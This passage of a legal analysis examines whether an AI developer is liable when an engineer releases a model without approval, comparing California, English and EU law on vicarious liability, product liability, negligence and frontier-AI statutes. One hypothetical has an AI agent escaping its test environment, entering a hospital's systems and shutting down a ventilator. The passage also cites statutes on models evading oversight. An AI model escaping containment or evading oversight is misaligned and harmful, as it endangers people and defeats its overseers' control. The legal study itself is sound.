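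When the cases do not settle the matter, California courts return to the reasons for vicarious liability. In *Mary M.* the court thought that liability would lead cities to prevent assaults without weakening the police. In *Lisa M.* it could not tell whether extra precautions would improve or damage medical care, or whether hospitals could insure against the risk. The factory owners would argue that a developer can easily require two people to approve every copy of its weights. The company would argue that tight restrictions slow its researchers, including those who work on safety. The owners have the better argument here, since few researchers need to copy the weights outside the company by themselves. On the law as a whole, the company has a slightly stronger case, because planned sabotage of one's own employer is further from ordinary work than a fight on a building site, but a judge could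 easily leave the decision to a jury.

In *Morrisons* (2020), the UK Supreme Court applied a different test and refused to hold an employer vicariously liable for a similar act of revenge. Within the United States, where the factories are may matter as much as where the developer is, because a court first has to choose which state's law applies and may choose the state where the machinery was damaged.

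### When outsiders rely on the company's name

An employer can also be liable because outsiders reasonably believed that an employee was speaking for it, which lawyers call apparent authority. The belief must come from something the employer did, such as giving her a title, an official account or charge of a customer relationship. Under section 7.08 of the Restatement (Third), the employer is liable if acts she performs with apparent authority constitute the tort or let her conceal it, even if she does not intend to benefit the employer.

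The rule fits false statements best. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers on a committee that interpreted the society's safety code arranged for an official letter suggesting that a boiler device was unsafe, in order to help a competitor of the device's maker. The U.S. Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law because people had trusted the letter as the society's own.

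In variant A, suppose the engineer emails a power company from her work account, tells it that the model has passed every safety review, and invites it to connect the model to its control system. If the model then damages a turbine, the power company can argue that it relied on a false statement by someone who appeared to speak for the developer. It could make this argument even if she was secretly acting for her own gain.

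The owners of the wrecked factories can't use this argument, because they never dealt with the engineer or relied on anything she told them. The criminals were the ones who used her release. The argument also fails if she posts the weights anonymously. If she posts them through the company's official account with a note calling them safe, a business that trusts the note and suffers harm may have a claim, even though she acted from spite.

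### When the company keeps the release

A company can take responsibility for an unauthorized act by accepting it afterward, which lawyers call ratification. The act then has the same legal effect as if the company had authorized it. Under the Restatement (Third), the employee must have acted, or claimed to act, on the company's behalf, and the company must show its consent by words or conduct. The company must generally know the important facts, but it may also be bound if it accepts the act knowing that its information is incomplete.

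On the second morning of the early launch, an executive learns that the engineer opened access without approval and that thousands of customers have signed up. If he keeps the model online and collects the fees, a court could find that the company has adopted the release as its own. The company could then no longer argue that releasing models was outside her job. Keeping the model online for an hour while staff find out what happened would not have that effect, but continuing sales for a few weeks after a full report probably would.

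Ratification rarely applies when an engineer posts a model's weights out of a grudge, since she was acting against the company. It could arise if she had posted them in the company's name and the company then advertised them as a planned open release. California courts also consider how an employer treats the wrongdoer. In *C.R. v. Tenet Healthcare Corp.* (2009), the state's court of appeal accepted that failing to investigate or discharge an employee after learning of an assault can be evidence of ratification. A developer that praises the engineer for her initiative is therefore more likely to be found to have ratified the release than one that disciplines her and withdraws the model.

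A colleague's internal report can count against the company here too, because an executive who reads it and leaves the model online has the knowledge that ratification requires.

### When the company may owe punitive damages

Punitive damages could greatly increase what the company owes. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court indicated that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and that when the compensation is large, the limit may be about equal to it. Even at that lower limit, a company liable for a $200 million loss could owe $400 million in total.

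States differ on when an employer must pay for an employee's outrageous conduct. Some require payment whenever the employee acted within the scope of employment, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Alabama's use of such a rule in *Pacific Mutual v. Haslip* (1991). Others follow the older Restatements and require, for example, that the employer approved the act or that the employee was a manager.

California's rule is stricter for claimants. Under section 3294 of its Civil Code, they must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than they need for compensation. Malice includes despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. Subdivision (b) then protects the employer unless it did at least one of the following:

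- It knew in advance that the employee was unfit and employed her in conscious disregard of others' rights or safety.
- It authorized or ratified her wrongful conduct.
- It was itself guilty of malice, oppression or fraud.

If the employer is a corporation, an officer, a director or a "managing agent" must have had that knowledge, given that approval or committed that wrong.

In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that a managing agent must have enough independent authority that her decisions ultimately determine corporate policy. The power to hire and fire is not sufficient. The case arose after a manager fired Thomas White, a convenience store worker, for testifying for a colleague at an unemployment hearing. The manager qualified because she ran eight stores with at least 65 employees and had wide discretion over how they operated. In *Roby v. McKesson Corp.*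 (2009), the court explained that corporate policy means general principles or rules that a company intends its staff to follow consistently. It found that a supervisor of four people did not qualify as a managing agent.

An ordinary engineer at an AI developer is not a managing agent, and neither is a team leader who only applies the release procedure. An executive who writes that procedure, or decides when staff may depart from it, probably is. In variant A, the company could owe punitive damages if such an executive privately told the engineer to ignore the remaining reviews, knowing what the model could do. If no such executive was involved, it probably would not. In variant B it should not owe them, because ordinary carelessness is not malice. In variant C the engineer may have acted with malice, but that alone would not make the company liable for punitive damages. It would owe them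 if, for example, a senior executive knew that she had threatened to publish the weights and consciously left her access in place.

An employer's efforts to obey federal discrimination law can limit its liability when a manager breaks that law. Carole Kolstad sued her employer under Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, claiming that it had passed her over for promotion because she was a woman. In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that an employer does not owe punitive damages under Title VII for a managerial employee's discriminatory decision if that decision was contrary to the employer's good-faith efforts to comply. The majority feared that ordinary agency rules would punish employers who had trained their staff and adopted serious policies, and so discourage others from doing the same.

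*Kolstad* does not establish a similar rule for AI releases, although one would reward developers that enforced their release procedures. It interprets a federal discrimination statute and doesn't bind a state court hearing a negligence claim. Even under Title VII, it protects employers only from punitive damages. Congress had already capped the total of those damages and some kinds of compensation at $300,000 per claimant for the largest employers. In *Passantino v. Johnson & Johnson* (2000), the federal appeals court whose circuit includes California warned against letting employers avoid punitive damages by pointing to policies they did not carry out. It also denied the defense where the wrongdoer is senior enough to stand for the company. *Kolstad* also doesn't apply to federal criminal law, under which a company can be guilty of an employee's crime despite having a compliance program.

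In California, whether a developer owes punitive damages can depend more on the rank of the people involved than on the company's compliance efforts. A developer with an excellent compliance program may owe them if its head of deployment approved a launch knowing it was dangerous. If only a junior engineer was involved, even a developer with a poor program may owe none, unless its leaders consciously disregarded the danger of leaving releases unchecked.

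## How do English and European law treat an insider who releases something without permission?

English and EU courts generally apply the law of the country where the damage happened, so a California developer could face either system if the wrecked factories were in Leeds or Lyon. In England, the company would probably be vicariously liable for the early launch and the skipped test, but very probably not for weights that the engineer published out of a grudge. The EU leaves general rules on vicarious liability to its member states, but a company can owe damages under EU laws on personal data and defective products for something an employee did against orders. The factories' owners could not recover damages for their machinery under either of those EU laws.

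### The auditor who published the payroll

The leading English decision on a vengeful insider is the UK Supreme Court's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020). 12KBW's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants*, a case note from a London barristers' chambers, traces the grudge of Andrew Skelton, a senior internal auditor at the supermarket chain, to a verbal warning in July 2013. He had been using the company's mail room without permission for a sideline in health supplements. A package broke open, and the white powder inside caused a panic until someone identified it.

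That November Morrisons asked Skelton to send its auditors, KPMG, the payroll data for its entire workforce, including names, addresses, salaries and bank account numbers. He had done the same task the year before. He sent the data but kept a copy on a personal USB stick. In January 2014 he uploaded a file with the details of about 100,000 people to a public file-sharing site, hiding his identity with special software and an untraceable phone. He later sent the file to three newspapers, posing as a concerned member of the public who had found it online. None of them published it, and one alerted Morrisons, which immediately worked to get the data taken down and called the police. Skelton was sentenced to eight years in prison.

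Skelton's colleagues sued Morrisons. There were 5,518 claimants at trial, according to Inforrm's *Morrisons found liable in landmark data protection group action* (2017), and 9,263 by the time the case reached the Supreme Court. There was no evidence that any of them had lost money, so they claimed for distress. They argued that Morrisons had itself failed to protect their data and, alternatively, that it was vicariously liable for what Skelton did.

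The trial judge, Mr Justice Langstaff, rejected the claim of direct liability. He held that Skelton, not Morrisons, was the "controller" of the leaked copy, meaning the person who decided why and how to use it. He also found that Morrisons had adequate controls except over the deletion of temporary copies, and that this failing had not caused the leak. A warning about parcels was no reason to distrust Skelton with payroll data, and no set of procedures could rule out a rogue employee. The claimants did not appeal on this point.

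But Langstaff held Morrisons vicariously liable. Haynes Boone's *Revenge of the seething auditor* explains that he saw Skelton's task as, in essence, receiving the data, storing it and disclosing it to a third party. He therefore considered disclosure to the wrong people "closely related" to that task, even though it was unauthorized. The Court of Appeal agreed.

Langstaff was uneasy about his own conclusion because Skelton had set out to hurt Morrisons, and an order to compensate thousands of employees would hurt it more. According to HSF Kramer's *Morrisons the first successful class action in the UK for data breach* (2017), the judge worried that the court might become "an accessory to furthering his criminal aims", and he gave Morrisons permission to appeal. The same worry applies to an engineer who publishes model weights out of a grudge. If her employer has to pay for $200 million of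 wrecked machinery, she has hurt it far more than the leak alone would have. Still, the factory owners' loss is the same whatever she wanted, and if the company does not pay, they bear it themselves. The Supreme Court reversed the decision on a narrower ground.

### The close-connection test

An English employer is vicariously liable if the employee's wrong was so closely connected with what she was authorized to do that a court can fairly and properly regard it as done in the ordinary course of her employment. Lord Nicholls put the test in roughly these words in the House of Lords in *Dubai Aluminium v Salaam*. He admitted that it does not specify how close the connection must be, so a judge has to look at all the circumstances and compare them with decided cases.

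To apply the test, a court first identifies the functions, or "field of activities", that the employer entrusted to the employee. It then decides whether the connection between her position and the wrong is strong enough to make it right for the employer to pay.

The lower courts had relied on *Mohamud v WM Morrison Supermarkets plc* (2016), which involved the same company. An attendant at a Morrisons gas station swore at a customer, followed him to his car, told him never to come back, and then beat him. The Supreme Court held Morrisons vicariously liable. Lord Toulson described the events as a "seamless episode" and said that "motive is irrelevant." Langstaff and the Court of Appeal found a similar unbroken chain of events from the day Morrisons gave Skelton the data to the day he uploaded it. The Court of Appeal also concluded from *Mohamud* that Skelton's wish to harm his employer made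 no difference.

Lord Reed, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, held that the lower courts had misread both remarks. Lord Toulson had used "seamless episode" to mean that the attendant was purporting to act on his employer's business throughout, including when he ordered the customer to stay away, not that one event led to the next. Motive was irrelevant only because the court had already decided that the attendant was acting on his employer's business, so the reason he lost his temper could not change the result. The lower courts had also used a list of five factors meant for a different question, whether someone who is not an employee should be treated like one.

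The court applied the test afresh and held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable. Morrisons had authorized Skelton to send the data to the auditors, but uploading it to the internet was not part of his field of activities. His job gave him the opportunity to do so, but that was not enough to make Morrisons liable. The court considered it "highly material" whether he was acting on his employer's business or for purely personal reasons, and he was pursuing a vendetta. Nicholls (2020), in *No vicarious liability for a 'personal vendetta'*, expected the decision to come as a relief to employers of all sizes.

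Morrisons also argued that the Data Protection Act 1998 ruled out vicarious liability altogether, because Parliament had made the controller liable only for a lack of reasonable care. The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument, although it did not need to decide the point. An employer can therefore be vicariously liable when an employee breaches a duty that a statute places on the employee personally, unless the statute indicates otherwise.

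The Supreme Court confirmed the test in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023). An elder had raped a member of his congregation at his home after they had been out evangelizing together. The lower courts held the organization liable, but the Supreme Court reversed them because he was not acting as an elder at the time. It was not enough that she would not have been in that position if he had not been an elder. Lord Burrows said the same test applies to every kind of wrong. In a difficult case, a judge may check the result against the policy behind vicarious liability, but an organization's greater ability to pay does not justify extending liability. This gives the factory owners less room to argue for liability than they have in California, where courts openly consider who can best prevent and spread a loss.

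### Disobedience that serves the employer

The skipped test is the easiest case in England too.

The early launch is a harder case. The Supreme Court placed Skelton's upload outside his field of activities because it "was not an act which he was authorised to do," and nobody had authorized the engineer to open public access either. But English courts, like California's, do not let an employer escape liability merely by forbidding an act. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Co* (1862), a driver pulled across a competitor's bus and overturned it, although his company had ordered its drivers not to race or obstruct rival buses. The company was liable because a jury could find that he was doing his job, driving the bus and winning passengers, in a way the company had banned.

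English judges therefore distinguish a ban on how an employee does her job from a limit on what the job is. An engineer who prepares models for release and releases one too early resembles the bus driver, but an accountant who borrows a password to release one does not. The reasoning about motive in *Morrisons* helps the factory owners, since the engineer wanted her team to meet the company's target.

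### Payroll data and model weights

Skelton's leak is the nearest English precedent for variant C. He had proper access to a valuable file, copied it, and published it anonymously to hurt the company that had disciplined him. His job included sending that same file to an outside firm, but the connection between his job and the leak was still too weak to make the company liable. Most engineers never send model weights to anyone outside the company, so the connection is weaker still in their case. Even an engineer who delivers weights to the cloud provider that hosts them would be in much the same position as Skelton.

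The factory owners' case is harder than the comparison suggests. The payroll file contained the claimants' own private information, and Skelton wronged each of them by publishing it. The only dispute was whether Morrisons was liable for that wrong. Model weights are the developer's secret, so publishing them is most obviously a wrong against the developer. The factory owners would first have to prove that the engineer owed them a duty of care, even though strangers chose to commit the crime. English courts impose such a duty only in limited circumstances, for example when someone creates a danger that others can foreseeably exploit. Releasing a model with strong hacking abilities may create such a danger, but no English court is known to have decided this.

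The harm also differs, since Morrisons acted quickly and no financial loss followed, whereas a developer cannot recall published weights. But the size of the harm is not part of the close-connection test, so a far worse leak would not make the employer more likely to be vicariously liable. The danger of a leak matters when a court decides how carefully the company should have guarded the file.

*Morrisons* is also a poor guide to cases involving a company that regularly publishes weights. If an engineer there posts a model a month early to get ahead of a competitor, she is acting on her employer's business, and her case resembles the early launch. An engineer at a secretive company who publishes because she believes in openness is harder to classify. She has no vendetta, but her belief is probably a personal reason in the Supreme Court's sense unless the company shares it.

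### When the leaked material is personal data

Skelton's employer would have faced a heavier burden under today's EU rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to compensation for harm from unlawful use of their personal data. The controller is exempt only if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the harm.

The European Court of Justice's *GP v juris GmbH* (2024) concerned a company that blamed a disobedient employee. A German lawyer who was a client of juris, a legal database company, objected in writing in November 2018 to the use of his data for marketing. Two advertising leaflets addressed to him arrived in January 2019, and another came in May after he complained. When he sued, juris replied that it had a system for handling such objections and that an employee may have failed to follow instructions.

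The court held that a controller cannot escape liability simply by pointing to an employee who ignored its instructions. Employees may generally process personal data only as the controller instructs, and the controller must make sure that they do. If this defense were enough, the right to compensation would lose much of its value.

Under the judgment, a controller whose employee causes a data breach can still avoid liability by proving that no breach of its own data protection duties, including its duty to keep data secure, caused the harm. On Langstaff's findings, Morrisons might have been able to prove this, since its one failing had not caused the leak.

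The law is less clear when the employee acts for herself. Taylor Wessing's *Data breaches not excused by employee error* (2024), a law firm's note on the judgment, suggests that a controller may still be able to argue that the employee acted outside her duties and on her own account. The court did not address this, because nobody suggested that the juris employee had sent leaflets out of spite. In a case like Skelton's, a company could also argue, as Morrisons did, that the employee had become the controller of the copy she took.

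These rules matter to an AI developer only when a deployment involves personal data. Suppose the early launch gave the new model access to customers' stored conversations, and it repeated them to strangers. The company would have to show that its own safeguards were adequate, or that their shortcomings had made no difference. Showing that the engineer had broken its release procedure would not be enough, and a system that let one person open public access alone would be hard to defend. The customers would still have to prove that they had suffered harm, though it can be slight, and losing control of one's data can count. Under the GDPR, a court may award only compensation, not punitive damages. The factory owners could not rely on the GDPR, because their complaint is about broken machines, not personal data.

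### The new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. It expressly covers software, and under its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start), an AI developer counts as a manufacturer even if customers only use the model online. In the United States, the status of software under product liability law is unsettled.

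The directive applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after December 8, 2026. A model released on or before that date falls under the old directive of 1985, which does not mention software. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products* (2024), gives the original wording, "after 9 December 2026", under which neither directive would have applied to a product first marketed on December 9. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. Great Britain has left the EU and keeps its own statute based on the old directive.

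Only individuals can claim under the new directive, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The companies that own the factories therefore cannot recover any of their $200 million under it. A worker injured by a hijacked machine can claim, and so can someone whose home computer is wrecked by the criminals. The directive also covers medically recognized psychological harm and the loss of private data such as family photographs, but not purely financial loss.

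The injured worker must prove that the model was defective, meaning it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If her case is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its release logs and test results. If the company refuses, the court will presume that the model was defective. It will also presume this if the model failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement designed to prevent that kind of harm. A skipped test leads to the second presumption only if the law required the test, not if it was only company policy. A liable manufacturer owes the same amount even though the criminals helped cause the damage.

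### Can the company say that it never released the model?

A manufacturer has a defense if it proves that it "did not place the product on the market or put it into service". Placing a product on the market means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Putting it into service means first using it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has already placed it on the market. A developer that runs an unreleased model in its Paris office may therefore have put it into service and lost this defense.

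When an engineer releases a model without approval, the question is whether she or the company supplied it. The recitals to the European Union's directive give the company some support. They describe the defense as covering a manufacturer that can prove another person caused the product to leave the manufacturing process "against their will". A company whose rules prohibited the release can argue that it happened against its will, but it must also show that its own employee counts as another person, which the directive does not settle.

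In *Veedfald* (2001), the European Court of Justice interpreted the equivalent defense in the old directive, under which a producer was not liable if it "did not put the product into circulation". In 1990, doctors in Denmark were preparing a kidney for Henning Veedfald that his brother had donated. They flushed it with a fluid that another hospital's dispensary had made. The defective fluid blocked an artery and ruined the kidney. The local authority that owned both hospitals argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation, because the fluid had not left its control.

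The court rejected the argument. A patient has to enter the hospital's sphere of control to receive treatment, so it did not matter that the fluid had stayed there. A model on a developer's servers is in a similar position because customers access it there, so the developer cannot rely on the defense just because the weights never left its premises.

The European Court of Justice also said that the defense is mainly meant to protect a producer when "a person other than the producer" took the product out of production. The court mentioned uses contrary to the producer's intention as well, such as use before manufacture is complete, and said that courts must interpret such exemptions strictly.

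The company's best argument about the early launch is reasonable but probably fails. It is that safety review is part of manufacture, so the engineer released an unfinished product against the company's will. But a company can act only through people, and this engineer worked on releases, used the company's own service and supplied its customers for its benefit, so it is natural to say that the company supplied the model. If breaking internal rules were enough to make her an outsider, a manufacturer could avoid strict liability by writing stricter rules. *GP v juris* interprets a different law and does not bind a court on this point, but its reasoning about disobedient employees applies well here. The defense is even weaker if managers learn of the launch and leave the model online.

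The company has almost no argument in the case of the skipped test, because it meant to release the model. The engineer's carelessness affected only how well the company had checked the model first.

When the engineer publishes the weights out of a grudge, the defense probably succeeds. She acted against the company, outside its sales channels, and gave away something it never meant to supply, which looks much more like theft than a commercial release. The company might also argue that a file of weights is only information, which the directive does not treat as a product, but this argument is weak because weights do little except make software run.

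The company can use this defense without showing that it guarded the weights properly. If the same engineer had leaked personal data, the company could have lost its exemption under the GDPR because of poor security. With leaked weights, the injured worker would have to rely on national law to complain about poor security.

An unauthorized edit to a live product, like the two changes to Grok's system prompt, leaves the company in a worse position because it cannot claim that it never placed the product on the market. Manufacturers can normally escape liability for a defect that arose later, but not if the defect comes from software or an update within their control. Under the directive, a manufacturer has control if it performs the update itself or is able to supply updates. A developer that can rewrite its chatbot's prompt has that ability, so it would probably not help the developer to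 show that an employee evaded code review. A claimant would still need to have suffered a kind of harm that the directive covers, which does not include slanted answers about politics.

### The three variants compared

Factory owners in the EU would have to sue under national law for damage to their machinery, and national laws differ on when an employer is liable for an employee's wrong. A German employer can escape liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. A French employer can escape it only if the employee acted outside her functions, without permission and for purposes unrelated to her job. An early launch for the company's benefit would not meet the last condition.

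The table shows whether the company would be liable for the engineer's act under each of the main rules, provided the claimant proves the rest of the case, including a kind of harm that the rule covers. The last row applies only if the deployment exposes personal data.

| Law | A: early launch | B: skipped test | C: weights published from a grudge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restatement (Third) | Probably | Almost certainly | Probably not |
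| California | Probably | Almost certainly | Uncertain |
| England | Probably, if releases were close to her job | Almost certainly | Very probably not |
| EU product liability | Probably | Almost certainly | Probably not |
| EU data protection | Probably | Very probably | Uncertain, and the company bears the burden of proof |

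## Can the company be liable for failing to stop the deployment?

The company can be liable if its own carelessness let the deployment happen and led to the harm. This direct liability matters most in variant C, where the engineer publishes the weights out of a grudge and vicarious liability is uncertain at best. Three American states have also passed laws, with small penalties, that require the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks.

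In the early-launch and skipped-test cases, direct liability may add little. In *Diaz v. Carcamo* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that an employer that admits vicarious liability for an employee's careless driving cannot also face a claim for carelessly hiring or keeping that employee. If courts apply the same rule to model releases, a developer could admit vicarious liability for the engineer's mistake and avoid a trial about its own controls.

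### What the company should have done

Under California's standard jury instruction on negligent hiring, supervision and retention, the factory owners must prove that the engineer was unfit for her work, that the company knew or should have known this, and that her unfitness created a particular risk to others. They must also prove that both her unfitness and the company's carelessness contributed to their loss.

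The particular risk is the hardest part to prove. A quarrel with a manager is weak evidence of it, because many engineers have such quarrels and very few publish their employer's secrets. The trial judge in *Morrisons* similarly found that an earlier warning to the auditor was no reason to distrust him with payroll data. The owners would have a much better case if the engineer had threatened to leak the model, or if she had copied restricted files to a personal drive and nobody had followed it up. A complaint about hiring would succeed only if a proper background check would have revealed something similar. Poor training is a weak complaint in variant C, since she knew she was not allowed to publish the weights, but it could be a good one in variant B.

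The owners might also point to earlier breaches by other employees that went unpunished. Ramakrishnan notes that courts deciding these claims look at factors such as overall accident rates and the quality of staff training, so a company's record of breaches is relevant. But if the earlier offenders were rushing to meet launch dates, the company can say it had no warning of sabotage. The record is more damaging if, for convenience, colleagues had been exporting weights without approval, because managers would then have known about the gap she later used.

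A claim about technical controls avoids most of these difficulties because it does not depend on what the company knew about her. If one person could copy the weights to an outside server, the danger existed regardless of who held the job. The owners could add that no alarm went off during a very large transfer, or that she kept her access after the company had decided to dismiss her. The company would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, since the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a report on the theft and misuse of model weights in 2024, and developers' own security plans discuss insiders.

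Whether the company was careless to omit a control depends on the control's cost and the harm it would have prevented. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. For example, requiring two people to make any copy of the weights might cost the developer $2 million a year in delays and cut the yearly chance of a leak from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. If a leak would cause $200 million of damage, the control would prevent an expected loss of $3 million a year, so the company would be careless to omit it. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and jurors seldom do this calculation, but the example shows why a small chance of a leak can justify an expensive control.

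The crimes of the engineer and the hackers do not necessarily relieve the company of liability for the harm its carelessness led to at the factories. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which Ramakrishnan cites, a crime does not relieve a careless defendant of liability if the likelihood of that crime is what made its conduct careless. A model with strong hacking abilities needs guarding because someone may take it and use it for hacking.

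### Proving that it would have made a difference

The owners must then prove that the missing precaution would probably have prevented their loss. This is easier for some precautions than for others.

- If the system had required a second person's approval, the engineer would have needed an accomplice or a convincing lie.
- An alarm would have helped only if someone could have responded before she posted the file.
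- Punishing earlier breaches might have deterred a colleague in a hurry, but perhaps not someone who was ready to lose her job.

The claim about one-person access is therefore the strongest on causation as well as on carelessness.

A company with poor controls may also have poor records, which makes its failings harder to prove. Courts have sometimes responded by shifting the burden of proof. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that lacked both a lifeguard and the warning sign the law required when there was none. Nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court required the motel's owners to prove that their breach had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. The factory owners could make the same argument against a developer that kept no log of who copied its weights. This would help them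 show how the file got out, but would help less in showing that the criminals ran that model rather than another one.

According to Ramakrishnan, one practical reason courts relax the proof of causation when the carelessness is plain is that an American jury usually decides both questions together and returns a single verdict. One of his examples is *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had gone overboard and whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. No one could show that a search would have saved him, but a federal appeals court made the defendant pay full damages. Suppose the developer's security team sees on Saturday that the engineer has copied the weights but waits until Monday to call her, and by then she has published them. A court might let the owners' claim go ahead even if they cannot prove that a call on Saturday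 would have stopped her.

If the owners win in California, the company may have to pay for all of the machinery even if the jury puts most of the blame on the hackers. California generally lets a claimant recover all of her economic loss from any one defendant, though it divides damages for pain and suffering according to each defendant's share of the fault. The company could try to recover some of the money from the engineer and the hackers, but they are unlikely to have it.

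### The company's own rules as evidence

Suppose the developer's written procedure required two people to approve any export of weights, but its software let the engineer export them alone. The owners would show the jury the procedure as evidence that the company understood the danger and considered the precaution practical. Courts in many states admit such evidence, but they do not treat the breach of a company rule as negligence in itself.

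In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a suit over a collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court held that the jury should have been able to consider the police department's own safety rules on emergency driving. An employer's rule is some evidence of what reasonable care requires, because the employer knows the work. But jurors may conclude that the rule required more or less than reasonable care.

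New York gives companies with strict rules more protection. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), one operagoer fell on another while returning to his seat in the dark. The opera house's guidelines called for ushers to escort people returning to their seats in the dark. New York's highest court held that the opera house was not liable for ignoring the guidelines, because they went beyond what the law required. A developer could use that decision to argue that its two-person rule also went beyond what the law required. But if the model could wreck factories, the developer would have trouble persuading a judge that one person's approval was enough.

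One objection to admitting company rules as evidence is that it rewards companies for writing weak ones. If a developer's procedure includes the rule "two people must approve every export," claimants can show that rule to the jury. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer "staff should use good judgment," which gives claimants no specific requirement to cite.

A developer with no rule on exporting weights may be no safer from liability than one that has a rule, since courts do not let a defendant set its own standard of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have heard about by radio. Few tug companies supplied radios, but Judge Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The developer would be in a worse position than the tug owners if its competitors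 required two approvals, because claimants could use the competitors' practice as evidence against it. A vague rule also makes it harder for a company to prove that it took care when an employee evades a control that does exist.

The law of evidence also removes some of the incentive to avoid adopting precautions. American courts generally do not let a claimant use a precaution the defendant adopted after an accident to prove earlier carelessness. So the checks that xAI announced after the May 2025 change to Grok generally could not be used to prove that its earlier checks were inadequate. But they could be used against xAI if it failed to carry them out and someone was hurt in a later incident.

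The objection is strongest for precautions that go beyond what any court would require. A developer considering a third approval or an extra month of testing risks little by leaving it out. If it writes the precaution down and someone skips it, a California jury will probably hear about it. New York's approach is better here because it lets a company promise more than the law demands without adding to its liability. But it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to argue, after an accident, that its safety rules were unnecessary.

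### Models that never leave the building

Negligence has a further advantage over product liability when a model causes harm during internal deployment. Suppose an engineer starts an AI agent on the company's network without the required approval, to finish an experiment before a conference. The agent breaks out of its test environment, gets into a hospital's systems and shuts down a ventilator, injuring the patient. The developer has never offered the model to anyone.

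Ramakrishnan argues that product liability does not fit this case because a developer that uses its own model has neither sold nor distributed it. He reaches the same conclusion about carelessly storing weights, carelessly transferring them to a government laboratory for testing, and giving private access to an outside evaluator whose staff then steal the model. Negligence law can cover all of these because it generally requires anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm to take reasonable care. The patient could sue over weak isolation, missing approvals or poor monitoring without having to prove a sale.

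This gap matters more as developers rely on their own models. Ramakrishnan thinks developers might also use them for directly profitable work, such as trading on financial markets. Some of the most capable models may therefore do a lot of work before they have any customers, and product liability would not help an outsider they injure during that time.

Gabriel Weil also thinks that product liability leaves out much of what developers do, but he would fill the gap with strict liability. The patient would then not need to show what went wrong inside a company that may have kept few records of an unapproved experiment, which she has to do under negligence. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness when a model does something closely analogous to an intentional wrong or a crime by a person, and he would allow recovery for financial and emotional harm from such behavior. Both are proposals,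 and under current law the patient would probably have to prove a specific failing. The gap in product liability comes from American law rather than from strict liability itself, since the European Union's new directive can cover a model that a company has only put into service for itself.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, helps the patient a little by stopping the developer from blaming the harm on the agent's autonomy. As DLA Piper's *California delivers a new batch of AI-related legislation* (2025) explains, the developer may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so it can blame the engineer. That would not help it much if she was working on the company's experiment.

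### When a company rule becomes a legal duty

New state laws require a company to obey some of its own rules. California's *SB 53* (2025), which enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. New York's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same words. All three also require developers to report certain serious incidents, and the California and Illinois acts protect some whistleblowers.

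| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to follow the framework begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
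| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from January 1, 2028 |

The framework duty applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It does not cover a company that builds on another developer's model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A bank therefore would not breach the framework duty if an employee made an unapproved change to a chatbot that runs on someone else's model.

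These frameworks deal only with "catastrophic risk," meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A release rule written for other reasons is not part of the legal duty unless the company puts it in its framework. Slanted political answers are not a catastrophic risk, so neither of the 2025 changes to Grok's prompt would have broken a framework of this kind unless xAI had chosen to cover such edits. In the case of the engineer's model, if the company's framework requires a test of hacking ability before release, skipping that test can be a breach even if the damage turns out to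 be far below $1 billion.

The acts define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which is narrower than how engineers often use the word, but they also cover internal use. The framework must describe how the company reviews risks before it deploys a model "or use[s] it extensively internally," and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. It must also cover the protection of unreleased weights against transfer by "internal or external parties," so lawmakers had insiders in mind. Developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and these stay out of the public record. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers removed an earlier requirement to publish the internal assessments and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

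### Does one employee's disobedience break the law?

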